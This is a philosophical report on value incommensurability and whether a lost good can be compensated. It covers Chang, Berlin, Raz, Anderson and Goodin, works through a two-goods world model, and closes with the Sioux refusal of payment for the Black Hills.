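# Value incommensurability and whether a lost good can be compensated

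## The question and the terms it turns on

Philosophers call goods incommensurable when the goods lack a common measure. Friendship, knowledge and liberty are typical examples: nobody has a unit in which to say how much knowledge a friendship is worth. Some philosophers conclude that goods of this kind cannot stand in for one another, and from there it is a short way to the thought that a world without one of them would be a ruined world, whatever else it contained. In steps, the reasoning runs like this:

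1. There are several basic values, and they do not reduce to one.
2. These values are incommensurable.
3. So no amount of the others makes up for the loss of one.
4. So a future that lacks just one of them is worth next to nothing, however much it has of the rest.
5. All this holds whatever value turns out to be.

Line 1 states value pluralism. Its rival, monism, holds that there is only one basic value. The utilitarian Jeremy Bentham, for example, thought everything good was a quantity of pleasure. Line 4 resembles the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky's claim, in an essay on the site Read the Sequences, that value is fragile. Line 5 belongs to metaethics, which studies what value is and, in particular, whether things would be good even if nobody cared about them.

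The step from line 1 to line 2 already needs an argument, because pluralism alone does not entail incommensurability, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* points out in the revision by Andersson and Hsieh (2025). The philosopher Ruth Chang gives a reason in her *Introduction* to a 1997 collection of essays. Suppose that Mozart and Michelangelo were incomparable in creativity because music and the visual arts draw on such different excellences. Then Mozart would also be incomparable with a hopeless painter, whose few merits are of the same visual kind as Michelangelo's. But Mozart is obviously more creative than the hopeless painter, so a difference in kind is not enough to prevent comparison. Monism does not guarantee comparability either. Pleasure might be the only value and still come in different qualities, such as the slow pleasure of lying in the sun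 and the sharp pleasure of hearing good news after a long wait.

### Values and the things that have them

Liberty is an abstract value. A constitution, a career, a life or a whole world can have value because it contains liberty, and philosophers call such a thing a bearer of value. Lines 1 and 2 are about abstract values, while lines 3 and 4 are about bearers, namely worlds or futures with more or less in them.

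It is easy to confuse comparing abstract values with comparing the particular things that bear them. Chang, in *Value Incomparability and Incommensurability*, asks what it could mean to say that happiness contributes more to a person's well-being than the pleasures of eating. Such a claim has to rest on particular cases, and the cases differ. A good romantic relationship adds more to a life than a favourite dessert does, but the best meal of a lifetime may well add more than the small happiness of a birthday greeting from a distant acquaintance. Chang concludes that two abstract values could be incomparable although many of their bearers are comparable. A proof that liberty and knowledge are incommensurable in the abstract would thus leave almost entirely open how two particular worlds compare when one has slightly more liberty and the other has vastly more knowledge.

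### What "incommensurable" has meant

The word "incommensurability" comes from Greek geometry. The Pythagoreans discovered that the ratio of a square's diagonal to its side cannot be expressed in whole numbers, and Aristotle later applied the idea to goods too different to be measured in a single unit such as money. Modern philosophers use the word much more broadly. Andersson and Herlitz, in *Value Incommensurability* (2022), report that Bernard Williams found four claims it might express, ranging from the modest (there is no one currency for all values) to the drastic (no conflict of values has a rational solution). They also report that James Griffin found five kinds of incommensurability.

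Chang (2013), in *Incommensurability (and Incomparability)*, lists six uses of the word in the theory of value, setting aside its separate use in the philosophy of science for theories with too few concepts in common. Isaiah Berlin applied it to incompatible values, meaning that no world can realize both in full. For example, justice may require punishing an offender whom it would be merciful to forgive. Incompatibility makes some loss unavoidable, but it does not show that the loss cannot be compensated. Other writers mean that two values are irreducible. The beauty of a painting would reduce to pleasure if being beautiful consisted only in pleasing those who look at it. If there is more to beauty than that, and no third value underlies both, then beauty and pleasure are incommensurable in this sense. On that reading, line 2 only repeats line 1.

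"Incommensurability" can also mean what Griffin called trumping, where any amount of one good is better than any amount of another. For example, the use of even a little finger might be better than any quantity of chocolate. Trumping is close to the opposite of having no common measure, since it gives a definite ranking in every case.

"Incommensurability" can also mean that one value is no substitute for another. Someone who takes a thrilling job in a distant city loses the company of old friends, and the excitement of the work, however great, does not replace it. Chang recommends the old Aristotelian use, on which two values are incommensurable if no unit measures both. For example, nobody can say that the fairness of a progressive tax is worth three times the pleasure of a slice of pie. Finally, two options are incomparable if neither is better, they are not equally good, and no other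 positive comparison holds between them, as might be true of careers in law and medicine for someone choosing between them.

"Incommensurable" needs a fixed meaning, because an argument that used it in one of these senses at line 2 and in another at line 3 would prove nothing. This report follows the current usage of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, in which two options are *incommensurable* when neither is better than the other and they are not equally good. Two options are *incomparable* when no positive relation of value holds between them. A positive relation describes how two things stand ("better than"), not merely how they fail to stand ("not better than"). If "better", "worse" and "equally good" were the only positive relations, the two terms would cover the same cases. But Chang has proposed a fourth, parity, and the entry leaves room for it, so whatever is incomparable is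 incommensurable, but perhaps not the other way round. Other texts may use the terms differently. The encyclopedia's earlier version, *Incommensurable Values* (2007, last revised in 2021), used "incommensurable" for values without a common measure and "incomparable" for options.

### Ranking without a unit

A yardstick gives a cardinal measure of length, which shows that one stick is a foot longer than another, or twice as long. An ordinal ranking gives only the order. Because a ranking does not require a cardinal measure, things without a common unit may still be comparable. For example, the Pythagoreans discovered that no whole-number ratio connects the diagonal of a square with its side, yet the diagonal is visibly longer.

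Chang argues that goods can be compared even when no single unit measures them. No unit measures both the usefulness of a new car and the worth of a donation to Oxfam, the anti-poverty charity, but the donation might still be the morally better way to spend a bonus. Similarly, we can see without a unit of justice and mercy that a state's policy of proportionate punishment does more for its legitimacy than one traffic warden's kindness in not writing a ticket. Some comparisons also allow rough measurement, which is less than exact measurement but more than a bare ranking. Derek Parfit suggested that two poets can be compared more precisely than a poet and a historian, although in both cases one writer may be better than the other by some imprecise margin.

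If two values have no common unit, there is no fixed rate of exchange between them. Nobody can then calculate how much knowledge would make up for a given loss of friendship, and methods that depend on such calculations, such as cost–benefit analysis, are at best approximations. Two things can lack a common unit and still be comparable, but if they are incomparable they must lack one, because a shared unit would allow a comparison.

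Reiff (2013), in *Incommensurability and moral value*, rejects this separation. He holds that values are either both commensurable and comparable or neither, and that attempts to separate the two have caused much of the confusion in the debate. He argues from what morality presupposes, not from cases, and adds that counterexamples alone cannot refute such an argument, since people's intuitions about the examples might be wrong. That seems a lot to accept, because a person who thinks that a child's life matters more than a good dinner has ranked the two, and it is hard to see why the ranking should depend on a common unit. But even if Reiff is right, his view does little to support line 4. Without a common unit, the two worlds could not be ranked, so neither would be worse, whereas line 4 requires one to be very much worse.

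### Better in what respect

Chang argues that every comparison has three terms, because one thing is better than another *with respect to* something. She has called this third term the covering value or covering consideration. She uses examples such as chalk and cheese, which are a byword for things that can't be compared, although cheese is the better housewarming present. Similarly, oranges are better than apples at preventing scurvy. The covering consideration is often left unspoken, and two people who seem to disagree about which of two careers is better may have different ones in mind, such as income and a sense of purpose. Where the consideration doesn't apply to the things in question, there is nothing to compare. The number four is neither tastier nor less tasty than the colour blue, and we learn nothing about their value from this.

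Philosophers disagree about what can fill the third place. Griffin and Joseph Raz, among others, allow plain "value" or "goodness", as if abstract values had a standing order of importance. Chang doubts this. In her example, an emergency doctor could save lives for twenty hours a day but works sixteen and spends some of the remaining time on good meals. Although human life surely matters more than fine food, the doctor has not misjudged the worth of either, because what matters in that choice is a whole life that balances several values.

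The respect in which futures are compared could change partway through the argument in lines 1 to 5. It is trivially true that nothing makes up for the loss of friendship with respect to friendship, since a world without friends has less friendship than a world with them. But line 4 concerns how good a future is overall. Anyone who infers line 4 from the trivial claim has changed the covering consideration and needs a reason to think the same verdict holds overall.

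### Making up for a loss

"Making up for" a loss is also ambiguous. It can mean *replacement*, which supplies the same kind of thing again, or *overall compensation*, which requires only that gains elsewhere leave the whole at least as good as it was. Suppose a flood destroys a town's football ground. If the town builds another ground just as good, it has replaced what it lost. If it builds a concert hall instead, the players still have nowhere to play, but the town has been compensated overall if life there is on the whole at least as good as it was before the flood.

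Compensation can therefore succeed where replacement fails, even for ordinary goods. Griffin warned against treating irreplaceability as evidence of incommensurability, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates his warning with ice cream. A person who clearly prefers vanilla and chooses two scoops of it over one of chocolate may still feel that the vanilla does not replace the chocolate, even though the two options are comparable.

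The town with a concert hall might also be neither better nor worse than the town with a football ground, and not equally good either. Overall compensation has then failed because the town is not at least as good as before, even though it is not worse off.

Line 3 can therefore mean that nothing replaces the missing good, which is often true and does little harm to the future as a whole. It can also mean that no gain makes the whole at least as good, and incommensurability would support this if it persisted however large the gain. Or it can mean that the whole is always worse, which incommensurability, as defined above, rules out. Only this last claim lends support to line 4, and it is far from enough to establish it, because a world can be worse than a splendid one and still be very good.

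### A world with two goods

To keep these differences apart, imagine a world with 10 units of a good x, say friendship, and 10 units of a good y, say knowledge, written (10, 10). The numbers measure the amount of each good, not its value. More of a good isn't always better, since, as Chang remarks, a person can be too friendly. For simplicity, the example assumes that more of either good makes the world better as long as the other is present. The world then loses some or all of x and gains more y.

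If x and y had a common unit of value, we could calculate how much y would compensate for a loss of x. Suppose one unit of x is worth r units of y. Compensating for a loss of L units of x then takes a gain of r × L units of y. If r = 1, a world that starts at (10, 10) and loses all its x is as good as before once it reaches (0, 20). If r = 3, it has to reach (0, 40), or (5, 25) if it loses only half its x. In each case, the gain in y compensates for the loss overall but doesn't replace the lost x, which only more x could do.

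Without a common unit there is no r, and the sum cannot be calculated. It may still be possible to rank some worlds. Someone might judge (0, 11) worse than (10, 10) and (0, 1,000) better, yet be unable to say at what point the order changes. Between (0, 11) and (0, 1,000) there may be a range of worlds that are neither better than, worse than, nor exactly as good as (10, 10).

What becomes of lines 3 and 4 depends on questions that one can put to these pairs of numbers:

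- If (0, 40) is the best world still within reach, is anything missing from it that one may rightly regret?
- Is (0, 40) incommensurable with (10, 10), or is it better, worse or equally good and merely hard to judge?
- If the two are incommensurable, does adding y settle the comparison at some point, at (0, 1,000) perhaps or at (0, 1,000,000)?
- Could x outrank y so thoroughly that no amount of y would ever be enough?
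- Does y keep its worth in a world with no x, or are a million units of it then worth hardly more than none?

Line 5 adds the question of whether any of the answers would change if value depended on what people care about.

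## Whether something is lost even when the choice is right

Suppose that (10, 10) cannot last, that (0, 40) is the best world still within reach, and that people bring it about. They have chosen rightly, but nobody in that world has a friend. Philosophers call what is still missing after the best choice a *remainder*, and they often treat regret as a sign of one. If forty units of knowledge fully replaced the friendships, regretting their loss would be a mistake, like mourning a ten-pound note after changing it for two fives. Since the regret seems to make sense, some philosophers infer that the goods have no common measure and that the gain has not made up for the loss.

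### Berlin on goods that collide

The modern debate takes its idea of conflicting goods from Isaiah Berlin, a political theorist and historian of ideas. In *Two Concepts of Liberty*, his 1958 inaugural lecture at Oxford, he attacked the belief that all true values must in the end be compatible. He argued that this belief had done more than any other to excuse the slaughter of individuals for the sake of justice, progress or the happiness of future generations, because people who expect a final harmony can justify almost any sacrifice that seems to bring it nearer. He found no evidence for such a harmony in ordinary experience, where people have to choose between equally ultimate ends and can achieve some only by giving up others.

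In a later address, *On the Pursuit of the Ideal* (The New York Review of Books, 1988), Berlin called the conflict between such goods conceptual, which means that no advance in technology or goodwill could remove it. For example, if the strong have complete liberty, they are free to deny the weak a decent life, and nobody can be spontaneous and also plan everything in advance. Berlin argued that in a perfect world where such goods never conflicted, the words "liberty" and "spontaneity" would no longer mean what they mean to us. He concluded that we have to choose, and that "every choice may entail an irreparable loss".

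Berlin wrote that every choice "may" involve an irreparable loss, not that every choice does. An irreparable loss is one that nothing replaces, but Berlin often accepted that gains elsewhere could compensate for it overall. He defended compulsory schooling and the ban on public executions, although both restrict freedom, because he thought ignorance and cruel excitements were worse for us than the restraint that prevents them. He also wrote that he would give up some or all of his own freedom to avoid glaring inequality or widespread misery.

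In a 1962 television interview, Isaiah Berlin accepted security, peace and culture as adequate reasons for controlling people. But he refused to call the result more freedom, saying that "curtailing freedom isn't the same as freedom" (transcript on the Isaiah Berlin Virtual Library's *Two Concepts of Liberty* page). A society that gives up some liberty for security may have gained overall, but it has less liberty than before.

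Berlin says in the lecture that human goals are not all commensurable. He is rejecting the idea that all values can be graded on a single scale, so that we could in principle make moral decisions with a slide rule. Someone can reject that scale and still rank two options, as a man does when he puts a child's education above the child's freedom to stay at home. In the 1988 address, Berlin says that people can balance claims, reach compromises and set priorities, though never final ones, and he puts avoiding extreme suffering first among public duties. He also warns against dramatising the incompatibility of values.

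In the world with two goods, Berlin's thesis would be that some pairs are unattainable however well people arrange things. Friendship takes time away from study, so perhaps people can have (10, 10), (14, 6) or (4, 15), but never (20, 20). The thesis does not settle how the attainable pairs rank, and it does not support the view that a world without some good is ruined. If great goods must always give way to one another, every possible society lacks something of value. Berlin advised maintaining an uneasy equilibrium between the competing claims, which would be strange advice if every possible society were nearly worthless.

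### From conflict to uncompensated loss

Bernard Williams thought that settling a moral conflict differs from settling a conflict between beliefs. If a person finds that two of her beliefs contradict each other and drops the false one, she has no reason to miss it. But someone who breaks an appointment with a colleague to take an injured neighbour to hospital may reasonably regret letting the colleague down, even if she is certain that she did right. Her regret is a sign that the colleague had a real claim on her that she did not meet. Some philosophers conclude from such regret that the better option has not made up for the good in the worse one, and that the two are therefore incommensurable. But in this case she feels regret even though the options are easy to compare, since the neighbour's claim was obviously stronger.

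Williams accepted that some comparisons are easy even between values with no common unit. Boot, in *Problems of Incommensurability* (2017), credits him with the example of two societies, one with much more liberty and the other with only trivially more equality. Other things being equal, the society with much more liberty is better. Its members still have slightly less equality than they might have had, and they could regret that without doubting that their society is the better one.

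David Wiggins traced the loss to the lack of a common measure. The earlier version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry reports that he called two values incommensurable if "there is no general way in which A and B trade off" across all the situations in which they compete. A teacher may judge that a friend in distress matters more tonight than finishing a book, yet have no rule for how much reading would make up for a lost evening with a friend on other nights. Wiggins allowed that options can still be ranked in a case like this, and he called this the "common or garden variety" of incommensurability. He kept a separate, tragic variety for conflicts in which no true ranking exists.

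Chang explains how the lack of a unit is supposed to produce a loss. If no unit measures the particular goods at stake in a choice, neither can fully replace the other, so some value is lost whichever option a person takes. She adds that this holds even if one option is better, all things considered.

Her example of the thrilling job in a distant city supports this. She doesn't specify how good the job is or how close the friends are. Suppose the person choosing hates her current work, and her friends are about to scatter across the country, so staying would give her only a few weekends with them. Taking the job is then clearly better, but she still loses those weekends. Now suppose her friends are the centre of her life and the job will last only six months. Staying is clearly better, but she still misses six months of exciting work. Between these cases there may be versions in which neither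 choice is better. In every version she loses something of value, and the excitement of the work doesn't replace the company of her friends. So she can't tell how her two options compare from the fact that she would miss something.

Wiggins also used the variety of goods to explain weakness of will, in which a person knowingly chooses the worse option. Someone might keep watching television, for example, although he knows that going to the gym would be better. If an easy evening and a workout were just a smaller and a larger amount of the same thing, it would be hard to see why the smaller amount attracts him. If they are different goods, the temptation makes sense, because the workout doesn't supply the ease he would give up. Michael Stocker, who defended pluralism in *Plural and Conflicting Values* (1990), denied that explaining weakness of will requires incommensurability. Even if pleasure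 were the only value, he argued, a languorous lesser pleasure could tempt someone away from a sharper and greater one.

Martha Nussbaum asked how a single measure of value would change our feelings. In Chang's illustration, if one unit measured the value of both a child and a beach holiday, a parent's grief at the child's death ought to differ only in degree from disappointment over a cancelled trip. Our emotional lives would have to become much flatter. Elizabeth Anderson made a similar argument, and Joseph Raz found a related difference in people's indignation at being offered money to spend a month without their spouse.

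This is a good argument against measuring everything in one unit, because grief isn't a large amount of disappointment. But it gives no reason to think that goods of different kinds are hard to rank. No parent hesitates between giving up a holiday and giving up a child, and if anything, the difference in kind seems to make the ranking easier.

### Whether regret needs more than one value

Regretting that one passed up the worse option is puzzling. Johnson (1996) gives the example of a person who has taken the most pleasant holiday available but may still regret not having gone somewhere almost as pleasant. If choosing the less pleasant holiday would have been irrational, then she regrets not having done something irrational, which hardly sounds rational itself.

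Stocker's solution is that the less pleasant holiday was the best of its kind. If the pleasures of walking in the mountains and lying on a beach are different goods, a person who chose the beach has no mountain pleasure, and she can regret that. If they were one good, the better holiday would contain everything of value in the worse one and more, so she would have nothing to regret. Rational regret would then prove that there is more than one value.

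Stocker (1996) did not think all regret requires plural values. Even if there is only one value, he explains, a person can regret that the best option was not better still, or that she gave in to weakness of will. His argument applies when she believes she should do one thing but could do another, and rationally regrets not doing the other.

Johnson and Stocker were commenting on an article by Thomas Hurka. Their comments appeared on the Brown Electronic Article Review Service, a website where philosophers discussed new work. Hurka (1996) holds that it can be rational to regret losing a lesser good if it is a different instance of something good, even if it is the same kind of good as the greater one. Hurka is a moderate pluralist, but he argues that even a monist can rationally regret such a loss.

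Hooker (1996) explains the argument with a contrast. Suppose you can give a friend either pleasure X or both pleasure X and pleasure Y. If you give both, it makes no sense to regret not giving X alone, since your friend has X anyway. Now suppose you can give either five units of pleasure to one person, A, or ten units to another, B. If pleasure is the only good, you should help B. But B's ten units do not include A's five, so you can rationally regret that A goes without. Hurka says the same about pleasures at different times and about pleasures that feel different, such as those of eating bagels and discussing philosophy.

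He derives this from the proportionality view, a general principle that we should care about each good in proportion to its value. Before the choice, you should want B's ten units more than A's five, but you should still want A's five. Afterwards, your satisfaction about B should outweigh your regret about A but not eliminate it. McIntyre (1996) objects that on this view someone who picks one holiday out of ten ought to regret the other nine. That does seem too much to ask, but the objection is to the claim that regret is *required*. To account for rational regret, a monist needs only the claim that regret is appropriate.

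Stocker has a more serious objection. He sees no reason to regret watching the film *Fargo* at the cinema on 68th Street when he could have had the same pleasure on 83rd Street. But who receives a pleasure matters in a way that its location doesn't. A parent who must spend most of his free time with a sick son may regret having so little of it for the boy's brother. Stocker concludes that any theory on which this regret makes sense treats each person as a separate source of value, and so is pluralist, whatever it is called. Johnson likewise suspects that a second value is involved. Perhaps A deserves pleasure as much as B does, in which case justice matters as well as pleasure, or perhaps A is a friend.

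Hurka replies that one can care about how pleasure is distributed without treating each person's pleasure as a separate kind of good. It is simpler to add equality as a second value. He says a theory is monist if it explains the goodness of all good things in the same way, and it can do this while recognising that A's pleasure is not B's. His account also gives the right answer about the cinemas, because the pleasure on 83rd Street would have been the same in every felt respect, for the same person. Stocker's view, by contrast, multiplies kinds of goods very quickly. Johnson thinks Stocker's argument is a good one, but notes that on this view, if a scholar can regret not having written a different paper, that paper's value must differ in kind from the value of the one she wrote.

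McIntyre raises another objection to monism. Suppose that reading a novel by Edith Wharton gave more pleasure than reading a collection of her short stories would have. A reader might still miss the special pleasure of finishing a story in one sitting. McIntyre asks why the reader would miss it if its special character has no value of its own. The monist can answer that the stories were better in one respect, but McIntyre regards judging them by only part of what matters as a kind of error. Hurka replies that pluralists do the same when they say that an option was worse overall but better with respect to knowledge. Besides, a person can regret a forgone outcome because it would have been good, without thinking it was better in any way.

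Hurka's argument about A and B seems stronger. We can see that happiness given to B has not reached A without believing that each person's happiness is a separate kind of value. But on either view, regret does not establish that a loss is uncompensated. If Hurka is right, regret does not even establish that there is more than one value. If Stocker is right, it establishes only pluralism, which is line 1. His argument concerns people who believe that they have chosen as they should, and he distinguishes having one value from having comparable values, so a theory might tell us to choose the greater good over the lesser and still be pluralist.

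### Irreplaceable and outweighed

Two ice cream choices help clarify Griffin's warning about irreplaceability. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy contrasts choosing two scoops of vanilla over one of chocolate with choosing two scoops of vanilla over one of vanilla. A person who prefers vanilla can easily rank the options in both cases. In the second case she has nothing to miss, because the two scoops include the one she turned down, but in the first she gets no chocolate. If she misses the chocolate, it is because her chosen option leaves it out, not because the options were hard to compare.

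The same point applies to losses graver than a scoop of chocolate. If a fire destroyed the *Mona Lisa*, nothing could fully replace it, although Bradford (2024) grants in *Irreplaceable Value* that new and even more impressive works might restore the *quantity* of value in the world.

The same separation appears when we calculate values in the world with two goods. Suppose that a unit of friendship is always worth three units of knowledge and that knowledge keeps its worth without friendship, so that the two goods are perfectly commensurable. If the world goes from (10, 10) to (0, 50), it loses friendship worth 30 units of knowledge and gains 40 units of knowledge, so it is better than before by the equivalent of 10 units. If it had gone to (0, 20) instead, it would have been worse by 20 units, and at (0, 1,000) it would have been better by 960. In all three cases, the world loses the same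 10 units of friendship and none of its original knowledge. Knowing what is missing is therefore not enough to tell whether the world has become better or worse.

One option can be better than another even when its gain in one value does not cancel its loss in another. The gain only has to outweigh the loss. When a surgeon removes a gangrenous foot to save a patient's life, the patient is far better off than without the operation, but has still lost a foot. Some philosophers assume instead that a true ranking requires the gain to cancel the loss, so they treat any remaining loss as proof that there is no ranking.

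A clear verdict does not require a common unit either. Boot compares a society whose citizens have basic liberties and sufficient wealth with a richer society whose citizens lack those liberties. If basic liberties matter more than extra wealth for people who already have enough, the freer society is better, though nobody can say how many times better, and its citizens still go without the extra wealth. Boot also thinks that incommensurable values can leave us without a full justification for either choice when neither value is more important and the options differ significantly in both. Those cases are difficult because there is no verdict, but a remainder, such as the forgone wealth in Boot's example, is present even when the verdict is clear.

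The same mistake can arise when each option is better in some respect and we infer that neither can be better overall. In Chang's example, a commuter can avoid worrying about traffic by taking the train, or about delays by driving. Driving is still clearly more relaxing overall if the tracks are rickety and the trains hopelessly unreliable, even though the driver has to put up with the traffic.

Moral dilemmas are the hardest cases for this distinction, because the remainder can be terrible. In the novel *Sophie's Choice*, an SS doctor at Auschwitz forces a mother to choose which of her two children will live, and if she refuses, both will die. Henry Richardson concedes that the moral considerations on the two sides are not incommensurable, since each concerns a child's life. He still attributes the tragedy to incommensurability, because parents cherish what is unique in each child, so Sophie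 cannot adequately represent the value of both on one scale.

Richardson is surely right that neither child could replace the other. But it is clearly better for one child to survive than for both to die, and being able to compare these outcomes does not reduce Sophie's loss. The death of one child may also be just as bad as the death of the other. Walter Sinnott-Armstrong calls such dilemmas symmetrical, because the same consideration supports both sides. If the options are equally bad, they are not incommensurable, even though choosing between them is terrible.

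Sartre described a pupil who had to decide whether to join the Free French Forces in England or stay at home with his mother, who needed him. Different values support the two options. If he leaves, his mother loses his support, and if he stays, the Free French do without him. The irreplaceability of what he gives up is enough to explain why he would regret either choice. The options are incommensurable only if neither is better and they are not equally good. We can't infer this from his regret, which could be just as reasonable if one option were better.

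## What refusing payment for a good shows

Most people would refuse to end a close friendship for a million dollars, and many would take the offer as an insult. Some philosophers infer from such refusals that friendship and money are incommensurable. If they are right, everyday behaviour supports line 2 of the argument, and it might also support line 3, since no sum seems to be enough.

### Raz on companionship and money

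Joseph Raz imagined someone being offered money to spend a month without their spouse. Most people would refuse indignantly, yet many of them accept a better-paid job that takes them away from home for long periods. Raz explained the difference by what the exchange symbolises. Work and companionship are both parts of a life, and people may balance them as they choose, but taking cash for staying away treats the companionship as something for sale. Chang (2001), in *Against Constitutive Incommensurability or Buying and Selling Friends*, describes a similar pattern with danger. Most people would refuse a lump sum for exposure to a carcinogen, but many accept a higher wage for a job that exposes them to one.

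Raz then asked what a person must believe for her refusal of money to express a high regard for companionship. She can't think companionship is worth less than the money, or exactly as much. If she thought it was worth more, she should be glad to buy it whenever the price was low enough, but people refuse to buy friends as well as to sell them. The only belief left is that the two are incommensurable.

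Raz concluded that only people who believe companionship and money are incommensurable can have companionship. He called this belief "itself a qualification for having certain relations". In his view, someone who thinks money matters more than friends is not mistaken, but is incapable of having friends.

He had another reason for denying that companionship is simply worth more than money. If it were, he thought, people who give it up for money would be acting against reason. But most of us, on reflection, think their lives are poorer in one way and richer in another, like the lives of people who neglect their musical abilities to pursue something else. Money and friendship could then be incommensurable for one person and comparable for another, depending on whether each takes part in the social practice of friendship. This bears on line 5.

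### Chang's replies to Raz

Chang writes "incomparable" where Raz writes "incommensurable", and in this article she sets parity aside, so the two words cover the same cases.

She doubts that friends need any such belief. Someone who thinks her friendship is worth more than a dollar can surely still be a friend, though not if she would sell the friendship for a dollar. A belief about comparability might come from reading philosophy, and it would be odd if changing her mind about Raz's book showed that none of her friendships had been real.

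Chang also points out that incomparability is symmetrical. If friendship is incomparable with money, money is equally incomparable with friendship, so believing this can't express a higher regard for either. Someone can think that careers in law and music are incomparable without revering the law. When we call a great pianist's performance "incomparable", we mean that it is far better than the others. If Raz's argument relies on this loose sense of the word, it relies on ranking friendship above money.

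A ranking can also explain why people refuse both to sell a friendship and to buy one. Suppose a person thinks it best to avoid exchanging friendship for money at all, second best to have the friendship, and worst to have the money. She will then refuse both trades, although she ranks friendship above money. Raz considered this ranking and granted that it fits what people do, but he denied that it fits what they value, because they do not condemn those who choose money.

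Chang replies that whether choosing money is a mistake depends on what else a person has. If someone has the necessities of life but no close relationships or luxuries, and is equally likely to succeed in pursuing either, it would be a mistake for her to pursue luxuries. But if she already had as many loving relationships as a life can hold, and no luxuries, she might do better to pursue luxuries. So we can't say in general that people who prefer money to friendship make no mistake.

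People may also be reluctant to buy friends simply because friendship grows out of care and shared history, which can't be bought. Chang imagines that God offers to take a lonely man's yacht and give him a life with a friend in it. The man would be wise to accept. Similarly, anyone would give up a toaster to save a stranger's life, but nobody decent would let a stranger die to get a toaster. In her encyclopedia entry, Chang concludes that such cases are not cases of incomparability, because incomparability is symmetrical and so can't explain the difference between buying and selling.

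This verdict on what refusal shows about ranking seems correct, but Raz may still be right that good friends do not price one another. A person can refuse to put a price on something she ranks very highly.

Chang proposes that a close friendship is *emphatically better* than a million dollars, meaning that it is better and would remain better however many dollars were offered. She applies the idea to particular goods, not to whole kinds of goods. A slightly awkward friendship with the local butcher, consisting of pleasantries about the weather and each other's children, has some value, but Chang thinks a million dollars' worth of ordinary goods is better. In the world with two goods, people might therefore refuse to give up all 10 units of friendship for any amount of knowledge, yet give up the least rewarding unit for a modest amount.

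### Anderson on comparisons without a point

Elizabeth Anderson reaches a conclusion like Raz's from a pragmatist theory of value. She holds that to call something good is, roughly, to say that it is rational to value it. On her view, a comparison of two goods' overall worth has a truth value only if it serves some practical purpose. If it serves none, she calls the goods incommensurable. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that "indeterminate" would be a better word, because incommensurability requires it to be *false* that either option is better, whereas on Anderson's view it is neither true nor false.

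Some comparisons seem pointless. Anderson says that only philistines, snobs and prigs would want a ranking of the ten billion greatest works of art. Chang answers that the judge of a youth art competition may have to compare a comic verse with some subway graffiti, and a charity may have to choose whether to fund a Bach concerto or the display of a Picasso. Comparing artistic merit can be useful in these choices even if other considerations matter too. If every pair of goods could come up in a choice like these, Anderson's principle would never show that two goods are incommensurable.

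Anderson also thinks we should leave some choices to whim, such as what to do on a free Sunday afternoon. But even when we may choose on a whim, we can still have reason to compare the options. As Chang notes, a diner may pick chocolate cake over passion fruit mousse because she is in the mood for it, and still have good reason to compare how nutritious the two desserts are.

Anderson considers a person who can save her dying mother only by giving up a friendship. According to Anderson, people ordinarily approach such a choice by asking what the person owes to her mother and to her friend, rather than by weighing a life against a friendship on one scale, because love for a mother and love for a friend differ in kind, not in degree. Chang accepts much of this but denies that it rules out comparison. A painting by Monet is better than a crude finger painting because of its quality, not because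 it contains more units of beauty. Comparing two goods also doesn't commit anyone to maximising the amount of value in the world, since a person could compare her options by how well each fulfils her duties.

Even if Anderson is right, her view would not support line 4. If people can influence whether the future resembles (10, 10) or (0, 40), they have a practical reason to compare the two. If nobody could ever have such a reason, then on her view it would be neither true nor false that (0, 40) is worse. That would contradict line 4, which is the claim that (0, 40) is very much worse.

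### As well off, but differently off

A person can refuse any sum of money for a good while admitting that the money would make her better off. The Roskill Commission, which studied where to build a third London airport, asked residents what price would be just high enough to compensate them for moving to another area. Eight percent said they would not move at any price. In *Utilitarianism as a public philosophy*, Goodin thinks few of them would deny that £5 million would leave them better off, in some sense, than they were in a £5,000 house. He thinks they meant that no amount of money could replace the friends and other things they would lose.

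Goodin distinguishes two kinds of compensation. *Means-replacing* compensation gives people new means to the ends they already had, as when someone who has lost a leg receives an artificial one. *Ends-displacing* compensation helps them pursue different ends, so that they are as well off overall as they would have been without the loss. Offering a Mediterranean cruise to someone who has just been bereaved would be an attempt at this. Economists often ignore the distinction because they ask only whether a person is indifferent between what she had and what she has now. But she might be indifferent because both serve the same ends, or because they serve different ends that would leave her equally well off.

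Means-replacing compensation is close to what the first section called replacement but less strict, since an artificial leg serves some of the same ends without being a leg. Ends-displacing compensation is a form of overall compensation, which can succeed only if the old life and the new one are comparable. So Goodin's distinction does not depend on incommensurability. He explicitly rejects the idea that compensation fails because the lost good has infinite value or because no one can compare it with money.

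Examples from insurance show how a good can be irreplaceable and still have a finite value. The economist Richard Zeckhauser imagined a woman who would pay $5,000 to reduce her risk of breast cancer from 10 percent to 5 percent. By that measure, keeping a healthy breast is worth $100,000 to her, since $5,000 is 5 percent of $100,000. But she may reasonably insure herself only for the medical expenses, because an insurance payment would not restore the breast. In a real case, thieves stole a Constable painting worth £100,000 that was insured for only £2,000. The vicar explained that the owners had never intended to sell it and could never replace it.

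In *Theories of compensation*, Goodin (2010) is mainly concerned with what a government may do to people against their will. He notes that a state may close an unsanitary restaurant without compensating the owner, may do some other things only if it pays compensation, and may not do some things even then. He argues that ends-displacing compensation can't justify an otherwise wrongful taking, even if it leaves the victim equally well off. She must still abandon projects she chose, which disrupts the unity of her life and violates her autonomy. If someone sold your house without asking, it would be no defence that he got an excellent price, or even that you would have accepted it. An artist who willingly sells a unique painting has no such complaint.

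Goodin thinks that governments should pay this weaker kind of compensation when people have suffered an irreparable loss, but he denies that the prospect of paying it can justify causing the loss. In his example, a government can rightly pay £100,000 to the widow of a murdered soldier, but it should not use that figure to decide whether to buy flak jackets. A person can therefore be right to refuse an exchange, or to resent one that others force on her, even if its outcome is no worse for her overall.

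### The Black Hills

The Sioux Nation's refusal of payment for the Black Hills is probably the best-known case of this kind. The United States took the Black Hills, a mountain range in what is now South Dakota and Wyoming, in 1877. In 1980 the Supreme Court upheld a ruling that the taking was illegal. According to Teaching American History's *United States v. Sioux Nation of Indians*, the vote was 8–1, and the award was $17.1 million for the land at its 1877 value plus $88 million in interest, about $105 million in all. The interest matches a simple rate of 5 percent over 103 years. Annual compounding at that rate would have brought the total to about $2.6 billion.

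The Sioux have never accepted the money, which the government holds in trust. PBS reported that it had grown to $1.3 billion by 2011. The exact balance today is not public. Nauman (2025) reported speculation that the interest alone exceeds $1 billion. Nauman also reported that the Oglala Sioux president had asked the Interior Secretary to reject CNN's request for the accounts.

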